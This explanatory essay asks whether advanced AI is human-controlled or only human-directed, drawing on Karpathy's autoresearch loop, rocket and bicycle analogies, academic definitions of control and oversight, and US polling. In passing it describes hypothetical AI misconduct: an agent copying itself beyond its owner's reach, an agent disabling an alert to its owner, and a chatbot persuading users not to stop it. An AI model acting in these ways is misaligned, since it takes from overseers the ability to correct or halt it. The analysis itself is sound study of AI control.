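# Whether Advanced AI Is Human-Controlled or Only Human-Directed

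## The question and the comparison of a bicycle with a rocket

People direct an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they set its task or aim. They control it when they can also see what it is doing, correct it, and stop it in time to make a difference. With familiar tools, direction and control come together, and many people infer that a machine is under human control because a person chose its task. That inference is worth checking because some AI systems now work for hours or days with nobody watching.

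One such system, autoresearch, appeared in March 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built this small program, which sets an AI system to improve how a much smaller language model learns. VibeCodeHQ, a site about AI coding, quotes his description of the cycle: the system changes the code, trains the small model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The person writes instructions in a plain text file and doesn't edit the Python code. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy let it run for two days and 700 experiments. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, then ran it overnight on his company's data, with instructions to improve a model's quality and speed. He reported that it ran 37 experiments and delivered a 19% gain.

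Lütke set the aim for the night's work, and in the morning he could read the results and discard them all. While he was absent, the instruction file allowed the system to change only one file and put the file with the test data and scoring off limits, but these limits held only as far as the system followed the instructions. Karpathy stressed that the system writes arbitrary code and has access to the internet. According to Verdent, a vendor of coding software, the instruction file also told the system never to pause and ask whether to continue, since "The human might be asleep". Kahn describes a file that did include a rule for when to stop and report, which is hard to reconcile with Verdent's account. In both accounts, no person approved the separate steps. Lütke directed the night's work, and he exercised whatever control he had over it before going to bed or after getting up.

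Very little was at stake in this case, since the worst likely outcome was a poor small model and some wasted computing time. The dispute is about the same arrangement with a more capable system and a wider task.

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer picks. *Training* is the automatic process that adjusts those numbers, over many examples, until the model's outputs score well on some measure. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take many steps towards a goal without an instruction for each step. A chatbot waits for a prompt, while an agent, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) explains, needs less supervision. *Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Alignment needs its own term because the field's definition of intelligence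 doesn't require a machine's objectives to be the ones people had in mind. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, early researchers adopted a notion of rationality with roots in economics, under which a machine is more intelligent the better its choices serve whatever objectives it has.

### The two vehicles

A cyclist supplies the bicycle's power, and that alone keeps the energy small. A rider and bicycle weighing 90 kilograms and moving at 20 kilometres an hour carry about 1,400 joules, and hand brakes can stop them in about two seconds and five metres. The rider stays upright by making constant small movements of the handlebars and body, each in response to something felt a moment earlier, so an error of a few centimetres rarely grows into one of a few metres. If the road is the wrong one, the rider can stop and go back. Much of this is no longer true on ice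 or a steep descent, because the energy grows and the brakes are less effective.

Apollo 10, returning from the Moon in May 1969, re-entered the atmosphere at about 11.1 kilometres per second. At that speed, each kilogram of the craft carried some 60 million joules. A cyclist would have to pedal non-stop for a week at a steady 100 watts to put that much energy into a single kilogram. The crew's own strength did not affect how the craft moved, and they had no brake that would let them stop and think.

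Unlike a bicycle, a spacecraft coasts between engine firings, and the propellant needed to correct its course depends largely on when the crew makes the correction. Ignoring gravity, a craft that is going to miss its target by a distance *d* with a time *t* left needs a sideways change of speed of roughly *d*/*t*. Correcting a miss of 1,000 kilometres requires a change of about 4 metres per second three days before arrival, but about 280 metres per second an hour before arrival, and the tanks may not hold enough propellant for that. Somebody therefore has to detect the error early, while it is still small and hard to see. Other steps cannot be corrected at all, because a crew cannot reattach a stage that has dropped away or recover propellant that the engines have burned.

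The rocket was still under human control, even though the astronauts did not steer it the way a cyclist steers a bicycle and, strictly, did not choose the destination. Engineers had worked out the course in advance, and flight controllers on the ground followed the craft and could order changes. Most of the control lay with people outside the capsule, and much of it came before launch. The comparison is therefore useful for separating the question of whether a given person is steering a machine from the question of whether anyone can still change what it does.

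### The Moon landing as a mixed case

*Apollo and Automation*, an essay on David Mindell's history *Digital Apollo*, describes how two engineering traditions in the Apollo programme disagreed about how much the astronauts should fly. Missile builders were used to fully automatic vehicles and treated the crew as little more than cargo. They once suggested sedating the astronauts for the launch. The pilots wanted to fly the rocket off the pad by hand, and they yielded only gradually, after simulations indicated that steering a Saturn V into orbit with a stick would be far too unreliable.

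The Moon landing was a compromise between automatic and manual control. A computer on board the lunar module carried out most of the engine firings and manoeuvres of the descent. Engineers dropped an early proposal to have the astronauts approve each of the computer's instructions before it took effect. Instead, the crew typed commands on a keypad, gave approval at a few critical checkpoints, and could fly the module with control sticks. Near the Moon's surface in July 1969, Neil Armstrong used the sticks to fly past a boulder field in the landing area, which earlier surveys had missed, and reach clear ground.

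Even then, Armstrong steered less directly than a cyclist does. His stick sent signals to the computer, which fired the thrusters. He left the fast, continuous corrections to the computer and kept the slower decision of where to land. He could make that decision because he could see the boulders through the window, he still had time to act, and the designers had built the computer to take his commands at that stage. If any of these had been missing, the checkpoints and sticks would have given him no real control. A person who supervises an AI agent but cannot tell a good step from a bad one is in the position Armstrong would have been in without a window, able to give commands but unable to judge which ones to give.

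### Where the images come from

The bicycle comes from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who took it from an article on bicycle technology by S. S. Wilson in the March 1973 issue of *Scientific American*. The article included a chart of the energy that various animals and machines use to move a given weight over a given distance. Bicycle Network, a cycling organisation, quotes Wilson's figures as about 0.75 calorie per gram per kilometre for a person walking and about 0.15 for the same person on a bicycle. The cyclist used less energy than any other animal or machine on the chart. Jobs liked to say that the cyclist had beaten the condor, the previous champion, but Reed (2022) points out in *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* that the condor was not on the chart.

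Jobs was comparing computers to bicycles by about 1980. Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’*, describes a recorded talk from around that year in which Jobs begins the analogy but doesn't quite finish it. The article also describes an Apple advertisement from the period that used the phrase. In 1981 his colleague Rod Holt ordered that the Macintosh, then in development, be renamed "Bicycle", but gave up after about a month because nobody would use the name. The best-known wording, that the computer is "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds", appears on The Marginalian with the date 1990.

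Jobs admired the bicycle's efficiency. He does not mention handlebars or brakes in that passage, and later writers made the bicycle a symbol of control. In an Asia Times column, Ravi Kant argues that the personal computer always stayed subordinate to human intent, while AI also makes decisions of its own. Other writers use different vehicles. RealClearBooks' *Why AI Is a Train, Not a Bicycle* (2026) compares AI to a train. The software engineer Greg Wilson, quoted in 2nd Breakfast's *Derailleur of the Mind*, likens language models to e-bikes, which take people up hills they could not climb before but endanger pedestrians on the way. The e-bike shows that people can do less of the work without losing control of it, since the rider no longer supplies all the power but still steers and brakes.

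The rocket comparison is common largely because of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his April 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark (2018) compared the development of AI to a journey with all of humanity aboard. He credited his friend Jaan Tallinn with the idea that, with AI as with rockets, making the technology powerful is not enough, and people also have to work out how to steer it and where they want to go. The rest of the talk covers power, steering and destination in turn. Tegmark argued that people had always learned to handle technology from their mistakes, as when they discovered fire and later invented the fire extinguisher, and that this is a poor strategy when one mistake may be the last. He preferred NASA's approach to Apollo 11, which was to work through everything that could go wrong before the launch.

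His "steering" differs from a cyclist's. It consists largely of getting machines to understand, adopt and retain human goals, which is alignment. He was sceptical about building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, and keeping it under human control. He worried that it might break out, and about what its owners would do with such power. He hoped instead for a system that no one needs to restrain because its values match ours. Arbital's *The steering problem* uses the word similarly. It asks how to turn human-level abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated person, and it counts the ability to work without oversight among such a person's advantages. In both cases the steering happens mostly before departure, and if it succeeds, the system goes where people wanted it to go, whether or not anyone could have turned it around.

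The closest published comparison of the two vehicles is by the Australian inventor Ric Richardson. His *AI Is Not a Bicycle. It's Escape Velocity* (2026) contrasts a bicycle, which its rider pedals and steers, with a spacecraft that travels at 11.1 kilometres per second, too fast for human reactions, and needs only a mission. Richardson concludes optimistically that the machine takes over execution while the human keeps direction, because a machine "cannot want" anything and somebody has to choose the destination. Even if he is right, his argument secures only human direction. He does not explain how the person who defined the mission would find out that it was going wrong, or what that person could then do. The phrase "human-directed but not human-controlled" would describe his spacecraft well, but it has no identifiable author.

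The distinction between choosing a goal and choosing how to reach it is older than his essay. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, to meet objectives that people have chosen. In Conn's example of a car, most of us happily let software pick the route, but few would let it pick the destination. Delegation looks easy in this example, partly because a passenger can usually notice a route they dislike and tell the car to stop.

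### Where the comparison fails

An AI agent chooses its steps to reach a goal, and if a human correction would get in the way of that goal, the agent's planning may take the correction into account. Neither a bicycle nor a rocket has goals or plans its steps. A rocket can drift off course, but the forces that cause the drift don't adjust to people's attempts to bring it back.

Engineers can also use the equations of motion to predict, before launch and to good accuracy, where a given burn will take a rocket, which is why a crew can reasonably leave the flying to a computer. No comparable equations exist for an AI model. Its behaviour comes from training, and developers learn what that behaviour is by testing, so they can only partly predict what the model will do in situations the tests did not cover. The owner of an AI agent often can't rely on somebody else's calculation, as an astronaut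 without a control stick could, and has only a record of how similar agents behaved before.

In other respects, the rocket comparison makes AI look less controllable than it is. An operator can pause software, save a copy, restore it after a failure and run the same task a thousand times in a test environment, which isn't possible with a launch. Autoresearch discards a change that makes things worse and continues from the previous version, which is closer to a cyclist turning around than to a rocket dropping a spent stage. This advantage shrinks once an agent acts outside its test environment, because restoring a saved copy does not take back an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made.

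The sharpest disagreement about the rocket concerns the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used a fictional rocket programme to convey how little he thinks people understand about alignment. Its engineers are trying to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out calculus or orbital mechanics. A related analogy likens building a superintelligence to building a Saturn V with every human on board. Its defenders point out that the Moon is only about half a degree across and covers roughly one part in 200,000 of the celestial sphere, so a rocket launched in no particular direction will almost certainly miss it. By the same reasoning, the futures people would welcome are a small part of those a powerful system could bring about, and anyone who expects a good outcome should provide a plan for reaching one. On this view, a superintelligence could not turn out well without such a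 plan, although telephones and electricity could.

Critics of the analogy argue that human values are an easier target than the Moon, and that both AI systems and the values they acquire survive errors that would destroy a rocket. Some add that the full theory is unnecessary because approximate models are very often good enough. Engineers who kept missing the Moon could fit a rough curve to their results and correct the next launch. A defender of the analogy has answered that basic research does not work that way, and that people who lack a tool as important as calculus may not recognise what they are missing. The same defender concedes that the story illustrates what it would be like to understand alignment too poorly, but is not evidence that people are in that position. Many people who use the analogy overlook this distinction.

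That concession seems right, and it leaves the dispute resting on a question about AI that the comparison with rockets cannot settle. For a spacecraft that coasts, a small error at departure becomes a large miss on arrival. Finding out whether small errors in what a model has learned also grow as the system becomes more capable, or stay small, requires studying models. The critics' case depends on the errors staying small, and saying that values are robust only restates that assumption. Yudkowsky's side needs the errors to grow, but the size of the Moon in the sky is not evidence that they do.

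The dispute is also more about alignment than control. If the critics are right that good values are easy to instill in AI, people will need to correct advanced systems less often. But they may still be unable to correct them when they need to, or when they change their minds about what they want.

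## What directing and controlling an AI system mean

A company directs an AI agent when it gives the agent an aim, such as cutting delivery costs. This is true even if the agent cancels half the deliveries or nobody looks at the result. The instruction can be one vague sentence or forty pages, and the person who writes it need not know how the system works. Whether people also control the agent depends on what they can still do after giving the instruction.

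The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly distinguishes three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction, which this report calls direction, is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving the system, especially when people can't understand or instruct it by the usual means. The agenda's example is an "unplug" channel, which can override instructions from any other channel.

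That definition is circular because it explains control as the ability to keep control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control often fail to establish what control is, and they offer their own definition.

### Setting goals and achieving them

On this account, people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. A goal is a state of the world that they want, or a set of such states, any of which would do. Attaining it must also depend on what they do. The sun rises reliably, but nobody controls it, because it would rise anyway. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, because nobody can win it reliably.

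Chin and colleagues care about whether people get what they need, such as a steady supply of food, and their definition of being in control doesn't require anyone to control an AI system. It still applies to AI agents, because people use agents to pursue their goals. The definition has four requirements, and a person who relies on an agent can meet or fail each one.

People must be able to set goals and reset them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can save most of the holiday by changing the route or booking a later flight, but will miss the flight and lose the whole holiday by refusing to leave the original route. Giving an agent a task only sets the goal. To reset it, the person has to find out that the task no longer makes sense, and the agent has to accept a new one. Directing an agent therefore meets only half of this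 requirement and none of the others.

People also need a working *control loop*, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A heater with a thermostat runs a simple one. Each step can fail. For example, low sun may blind a truck driver, or he may see ice but not slow down, or he may brake too late. An AI agent also runs a control loop whenever it reads a file, chooses a step and takes it, so a loop doesn't show that people are in control. In Lütke's use of autoresearch, the agent completed 37 cycles overnight before Lütke completed one of his own by reading the results.

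Even a complete loop fails if its responses are too few or too weak. Under the principle of *requisite variety*, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put into mathematical form in 1956, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heater too small for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat measures the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, because a large heater set never to run at full power may be no better in a blizzard than a small one. The owner of an AI agent may have a similar problem if the only available response is to switch the agent off. That is too drastic for small errors, so the owner lets them pass, and they can add up.

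The last requirement is that sub-goals fit the larger goal closely enough. A delivery company sets routes, schedules and bonuses, but it leaves the driving to its drivers and relies on them to want to arrive on time. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter because it doesn't interfere with deliveries. AI agents often choose their own sub-goals, so their owners depend on a fit that they did not arrange and may not see.

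This requirement often conflicts with requisite variety. Rules that make a driver follow the company's wishes also limit how the driver can respond when a road closes, and narrowing an agent's permissions limits the work it can do as well as the harm. Chin and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people must give up some control over the details to keep control of the result.

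The definition gives an awkward answer when an agent reliably achieves what its owner wants but nobody can stop it. Under this definition, the owner controls that goal only until they want something else. A definition of control over the agent itself would have to include the ability to stop it.

### Acting and watching

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on research on company boards to define control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Directing a system covers only the first of these. In the same research, *oversight* means monitoring what others do rather than acting directly. People can oversee a system with or without the power to change what it does.

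Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight by timing. They use "control" for measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures, and they place oversight mostly afterwards or at the level of policy. Control in this sense can be automatic. A fuel injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in its limits beforehand, which they can do because they know the device and the conditions it will meet. Nobody can list in advance every situation that a general-purpose agent will meet, so somebody has to keep making judgments while it works. Oversight can help with that, but an alarm that reports odd behaviour helps prevent failures only if somebody can act on it.

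Putting a person into the process doesn't guarantee that they can act. Manheim and Homewood warn that the person may be there only to tick a box, in a process designed without room for independent judgment. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer, was better placed when alarms signalled a nuclear attack in 1983, and he correctly concluded that the system had malfunctioned. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), point out that he had 30 minutes to decide and understood the limits of the machine's analysis. They contrast a person "in the loop", who can halt a process as Petrov could, with a person "on the loop", who supervises from further away. People on the loop get bored, and systems that decide in milliseconds leave them no time to object. Leins and Kaspersen conclude that being on the loop will almost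 certainly not enable anyone to do what Petrov did.

Their conclusion holds for a lone supervisor who has to react quickly, but an organisation can arrange its oversight so that nobody has to react quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for a successful intervention: enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way of stopping or limiting the activity. Narrow permissions, automatic monitoring and well-tested procedures can help meet these conditions without a person approving every action. The paper also notes that the authority to shut a system down is of little use if an organisation has no acceptable way to run essential services without that system.

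### Lists of powers

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much control people must lose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". "Direct" means more here than giving a task, because anyone who can reliably direct a model can also redirect it. The wording leaves open whether losing one of these abilities is enough. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, describes a more complete loss, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If people can no longer redirect a model but its developer can still switch it off, that might count as a loss of control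 under the Code but not under the Report.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, gives a longer list. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, described Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* as a warning that increasingly capable systems will absorb human power. The paper's summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, defines meaningful human control by five properties, which do not include setting the original goal. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits that it stays within, reverse particular decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

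The list also omits time, although speed is central to Aguirre's argument that nobody could have such control over a superintelligence. An override that takes a minute to use is useless if the decision takes effect in a second and can't be undone.

A stop button also gives people little control if the system can influence whether anyone presses it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) mathematically defines shutdown instructability. This is a variant of *corrigibility*, which requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them.

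A small calculation shows why obedience alone is not enough. Suppose that stopping a chatbot would benefit half of its users by one unit and harm the other half by one unit, that letting it continue gives every user zero, and that users know which group they are in. If the chatbot lets them decide and then obeys, the first half stop it and gain one unit each, the rest let it continue and gain nothing, and the average gain is ½. If it instead persuades everyone not to stop it, it never disobeys an instruction, but the average gain is 0, the same as with no stop button.

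Philosophers use the phrase *meaningful human control* differently from Aguirre. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, gave it a philosophical basis. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

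The Delft philosophers' two conditions for machines are *tracking* and *tracing*. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. It meets the tracing condition if its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their responsibility for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) later tried to translate the idea into properties that developers can act on.

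A system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions at a moment when nobody was able to halt it. A weapon could meet the tracking condition by holding its fire near a hospital while no operator was watching, because its designers had built it to recognise one. That is closer to alignment than to an ability to correct the weapon. The tracing condition also requires somebody to answer for the result, which the lists of powers omit, but knowing who is responsible for a mistake doesn't prevent it. Liu and Xu also state a more practical demand. People should define a system's goals, which is direction, and keep final authority over crucial choices, including the ability to reject or alter what the system produces, which is control.

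### From explicit orders to full delegation

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), distinguishes four types of control, from explicit orders to full delegation. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues summarise them in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). A system under explicit control follows orders literally, while one under implicit control applies common sense to them. A system under aligned control works out what the person probably wants. A system under delegated control acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

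Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car needs no command and stops at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

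Yampolskiy also argues that complete explicit control is impossible, because no system can carry out the order "Disobey me". Obeying it would require disobeying it. The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to AI. Soldiers couldn't carry out that order either, yet generals still command armies. The paradox rules out only control that covers every conceivable order. Chin and colleagues also conclude that control is never absolute, but for more practical reasons: control loops are imperfect, no system can deal with every disturbance, and delegating a task always hands over some power.

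A person's orders determine less of what happens as the scale moves from literal obedience to full delegation. Uuk and colleagues explain that Yampolskiy considers literal obedience unsafe and full delegation a loss of control, and that developers trade safety against control in the types between them. Under full delegation, people contribute only a standing aim, that the system do what they would approve of, which is a very limited form of direction.

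However, the scale measures how much a system interprets its orders, not whether anyone can stop it. A car that chooses its own destinations but has a brake pedal that always works is under more control than a car that follows orders literally but accepts them only once a day. Even with the brake pedal, somebody has to interpret whether "stop" means at once or at the next safe place, and a car that obeys the order but gets this wrong can kill its passenger.

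The philosopher Sven Nyholm distinguishes direct from indirect control, and robust from fragile control. A cyclist controls a bicycle directly. A shepherd controls a flock indirectly, through a dog, and can move the whole flock without controlling each sheep. Control is robust if it would survive a change of circumstances, and fragile if it would not. Direct control can be fragile, since a cyclist can lose control on ice, while a company's indirect control over its drivers can survive bad weather and staff changes.

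People control AI agents mostly indirectly, through training, permissions and written instructions. The instruction that confined autoresearch to one file was a fragile form of indirect control. Locking the other files would have been just as indirect but more robust.

### Four test cases

If direction and control are separate, each should be possible without the other. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, a forum post, sets out control and alignment in a two-by-two grid, and a similar grid works for direction and control. The post concludes that people may have to accept aligned systems "that we have no real control over". Uuk and colleagues, however, hold that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. The forum post seems closer to the truth, because although a perfectly aligned system would presumably stop when people asked it to, they would not know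 when to ask if they could not follow its work.

Suppose a doctor asks a diagnostic tool to examine a scan, disagrees with its finding and enters a different one. Liu and Xu discuss such a tool and insist that the doctor's correction must take effect. If the software can override the correction, the doctor still directs the tool but no longer controls the diagnosis.

A person can direct an AI system without controlling it. For example, a shop owner might tell an agent to clear old stock, give it the power to change prices and write to customers, and then board a ten-hour flight with no internet connection. If the agent misreads the task, the owner won't find out until landing and can't take back the emails it has sent. A milder version of this is already common. Laurynas Adomaitis, writing for the Swedish research institute RISE, reports that his interviewee Sverker Janson can have seven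 agents running at once. People who work this way check in occasionally and step in when something looks wrong, but they can't really see what each agent is doing.

People can control a system without directing it. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray put a small self-copying program into a simulated computer. Its descendants mutated, and some became parasites that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Ray had not given the parasites a task, but he could inspect them and halt the simulation at any time. A present-day counterpart would be a model that had picked up an aim nobody intended but was confined to a sealed test environment. Uuk and colleagues note that people might still control a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

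An AI system is neither directed nor controlled if no person set its aim and no person can reliably stop it. This would be true of an agent that copied itself onto computers its owner didn't know about, if the copies kept running after the owner closed the account and pursued a goal nobody had asked for.

Someone who assumes an AI system is under human control because a person chose its task would be wrong in only one of the four cases, the shop owner's. That case is also the most like ordinary work with agents.

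### Who is in control, and at what level

The term "human-controlled" doesn't specify which humans have control. Uuk and colleagues consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A user, a government or humanity as a whole may have a different degree of control than the developers, as they do in the four cases.

| Case | User | Developer | State | Humanity |
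|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with a diagnostic tool | Controls each diagnosis | Controls the tool's design and updates | Can restrict or withdraw the tool | Keeps control through these groups |
| Shop owner on a flight | Has no control until landing | May be able to suspend the agent, if somebody notices | Can set rules, but is too slow to affect one night | Keeps control of everything that matters to it |
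| Ray's simulated programs | Ray has full control | Ray again | Has no reason to act | Keeps control, because the programs stay inside the simulation |
| Agent that has copied itself | Has none | Can change later models but not recall the copies | May be able to seize some of the computers | Depends on what the copies can do |

Whether someone is in control depends as much on the level of the goal as on the person. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*) of a goal *g* and a system *s*, which is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a goal *g* if they have some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". They don't have to control the goals beneath *g*. For example, the delivery company is in control of whether parcels arrive on time, even though the driver controls how to take the corner.

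The shop owner has lost control of tonight's prices but still controls the business. A loss of control at a low level can spread upwards, though, as it did for the tourist who would not change routes. If the agent sells the whole stock below cost and the shop closes, the owner has lost the larger goal as well. Conversely, a government may be unable to follow any of the decisions made by the agents in its country but still be able to ban them, provided that the country can manage without them.

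Uuk and colleagues also use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In an *active* loss, a system acts against or around human oversight. In a *passive* loss, people hand over important decisions, because of competition or trust in the system, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for them to judge or reverse. The loss would be active if the shop owner's agent switched off the alert that would have reached the owner on the plane. It would be passive if the owner stopped checking after a dozen good trips and eventually forgot how to price the stock. The owner might keep giving the agent tasks in both cases, so continuing to issue instructions is not evidence that people have kept control.

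People can also lose control of a goal without any AI system gaining control of it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a court swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. The judges are less able to reach sound verdicts, although no AI system has replaced or resisted them.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One objection is that control is just frequent direction. A cyclist moving the handlebars gives the bicycle a new direction many times a minute, and a manager instructing an agent does the same thing, but only once an hour. On this view, people who direct a system less often have less control over it. Chin and colleagues themselves insist that control is a matter of degree.

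The objection is right that control comes in degrees and that repeated instructions can amount to control. But they do so only if the person checks what has happened between instructions and the system responds. Without that, more direction adds no control. A longer, more careful instruction doesn't let the owner call an agent back, just as a more detailed address on a parcel doesn't let the sender retrieve it.

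A difference of degree can also determine whether something happens at all. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, a bicycle that can stop in five metres will stop in time, while one that needs fifteen will not. With an AI agent, what matters is whether people can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes permanent, and that depends on the harm. If an agent runs a shop while the owner is on a ten-hour flight, the owner can still correct a wrong price on a lamp that nobody has bought after landing, but it is too late to recall a message that revealed customers' addresses. So "controlled" is often too coarse a description of a whole system, and it is more useful to ask which of its possible mistakes people could catch in time.

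The answer can also seem to depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with human inspectors at the end. Managers can describe this as one system with people in the loop, which makes the inspection a form of control, or as an automatic line that people check afterwards, which makes the inspection oversight. The choice affects how they document and manage the line, but it doesn't by itself affect whether a faulty product gets past the inspectors.

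Some social theorists reject the idea of control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that nobody can command a complex social system from outside. People can only disturb it, and would do better to observe how it works and shape the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this approach is very close to what a delivery company does when it controls its drivers through constraints and incentives. They add that without the concept of control, people can't distinguish somebody who can steer a situation towards their goals from somebody who can't.

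## What the public and AI researchers believe about human control

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but seldom whether people control it now. Questions that mention "control" usually concern what respondents want, or how much say they have in their own lives. The share who believe humans are in full control therefore has to be inferred from answers to other questions, and those answers don't suggest that the public is confident.

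### What people want and what they believe

About 8 in 10 US adults consider it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The center conducted the poll between 24 and 28 September 2026 (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

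This answer expresses a wish. Someone who is sure that humans have full control could give it, and so could someone who thinks humans are about to lose control. The word "stays" also implies that people have control now, which the question doesn't test.

People also want a human to make the final decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults, which Rutgers-led researchers conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The questions covered decisions about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make these decisions unsupervised, and roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wouldn't want AI involved at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist as long as it didn't make the final decision. The sample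 wasn't random, although the researchers used quotas and weights to make it resemble the population. The survey also didn't measure whether respondents think a manager who makes the final decision would notice a bad recommendation.

YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would tell the heads of the biggest AI companies, and reports that they want AI kept "firmly under human control". Software also analysed the interviews, so the phrase may not be the participants' own. The participants volunteered and were not a nationally representative sample. In the British version, with more than 1,200 adults, YouGov lists control among people's worries, along with trust and misuse.

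A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer to measuring what people believe. The institute reported in October 2025 that just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Most respondents were therefore unaware of an ability that matters for control. This doesn't show that they believed people can always shut AI down, because some may have had no view. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also decided which answers counted as accurate.

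In the Rutgers survey, 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when all respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and they got 49% right. Daily users often give AI systems tasks, so this fits the idea that directing a system makes people feel in charge of it. The support is only indirect, because people can feel they understand a system without feeling able to stop it.

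The poll questions closest to the distinction between direction and control come from California Insider's survey of its own readers. In *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, 76% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives humans did not explicitly specify, and 73% believed such systems will produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. Readers who answer such a poll may well be more alarmed than the public. Neither statement covers an agent that does exactly the task it was given but that nobody can stop.

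Polls about danger don't show whether people believe AI is under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac, added that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone who fears that criminals will use AI assumes it will do what the criminals want, so that person can be very worried and still believe that AI is entirely under human control.

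Polls on extinction have the same problem. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, although only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of the 27% may have been thinking of a war that people fight with AI, and others of an AI that nobody can stop. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, but worry about lost jobs alone could explain that answer.

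### What people hear in the word "control"

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans directly about their personal control over AI. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults from a randomly recruited panel between 9 and 15 June 2025 and asked how much control they thought they had in whether AI "is used in their lives". A great deal or quite a bit was the answer from 13%, while 30% said some and 57% said not too much or none. When asked a further question, 61% said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

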